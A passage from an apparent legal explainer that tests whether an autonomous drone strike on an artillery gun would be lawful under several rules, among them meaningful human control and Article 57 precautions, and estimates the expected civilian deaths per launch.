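| Ban on targeting people | Yes, because it looks for a gun, even though the gun has a crew | The crew is trying to surrender |
| Risk assessment | Yes, if officials find the risk tolerable | Officials tolerate too much |
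| Limits on target, area and time | Yes, because the gun is military by nature and the limits are tight | The gun is beside a clinic |
| Meaningful human control | No, if she must be able to stop an attack; yes, if setting its limits is enough | With a video link, she trusts the drone and fails to look closely |
| Existing law | Yes, if the weapon passed its review and she took feasible precautions | Any of the mistakes above |
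| The experts' text of September 2026 | Probably, and it has no binding force of its own | Much the same as under existing law |

Of these rules, only the strict version of human control clearly forbids the launch. It might have saved the family in the lorry if the captain had watched the video and recognised the pipes. But it would also make the drone useless wherever the enemy could jam its signal, and the captain might then use artillery instead and kill more people.

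Most of the other rules are better at preventing wrong identifications than at preventing harm to civilians when the target is correctly identified. If one gun in 50 stands beside an occupied house, 1,000 successful launches will hit about 20 such guns, whereas the tests suggest no more than about one wrong attack. The captain may know the one-in-50 figure before she launches. With four people in each house, the average is at most 0.08 civilian deaths per launch, which a lawyer might well accept as proportionate for a gun that is shelling a bridge full of refugees. To prevent those deaths, someone would have to find out which houses were occupied and keep the drone away from them. Article 57 already requires this where feasible, but a captain with two minutes and no scouts could truthfully say that it wasn't feasible.
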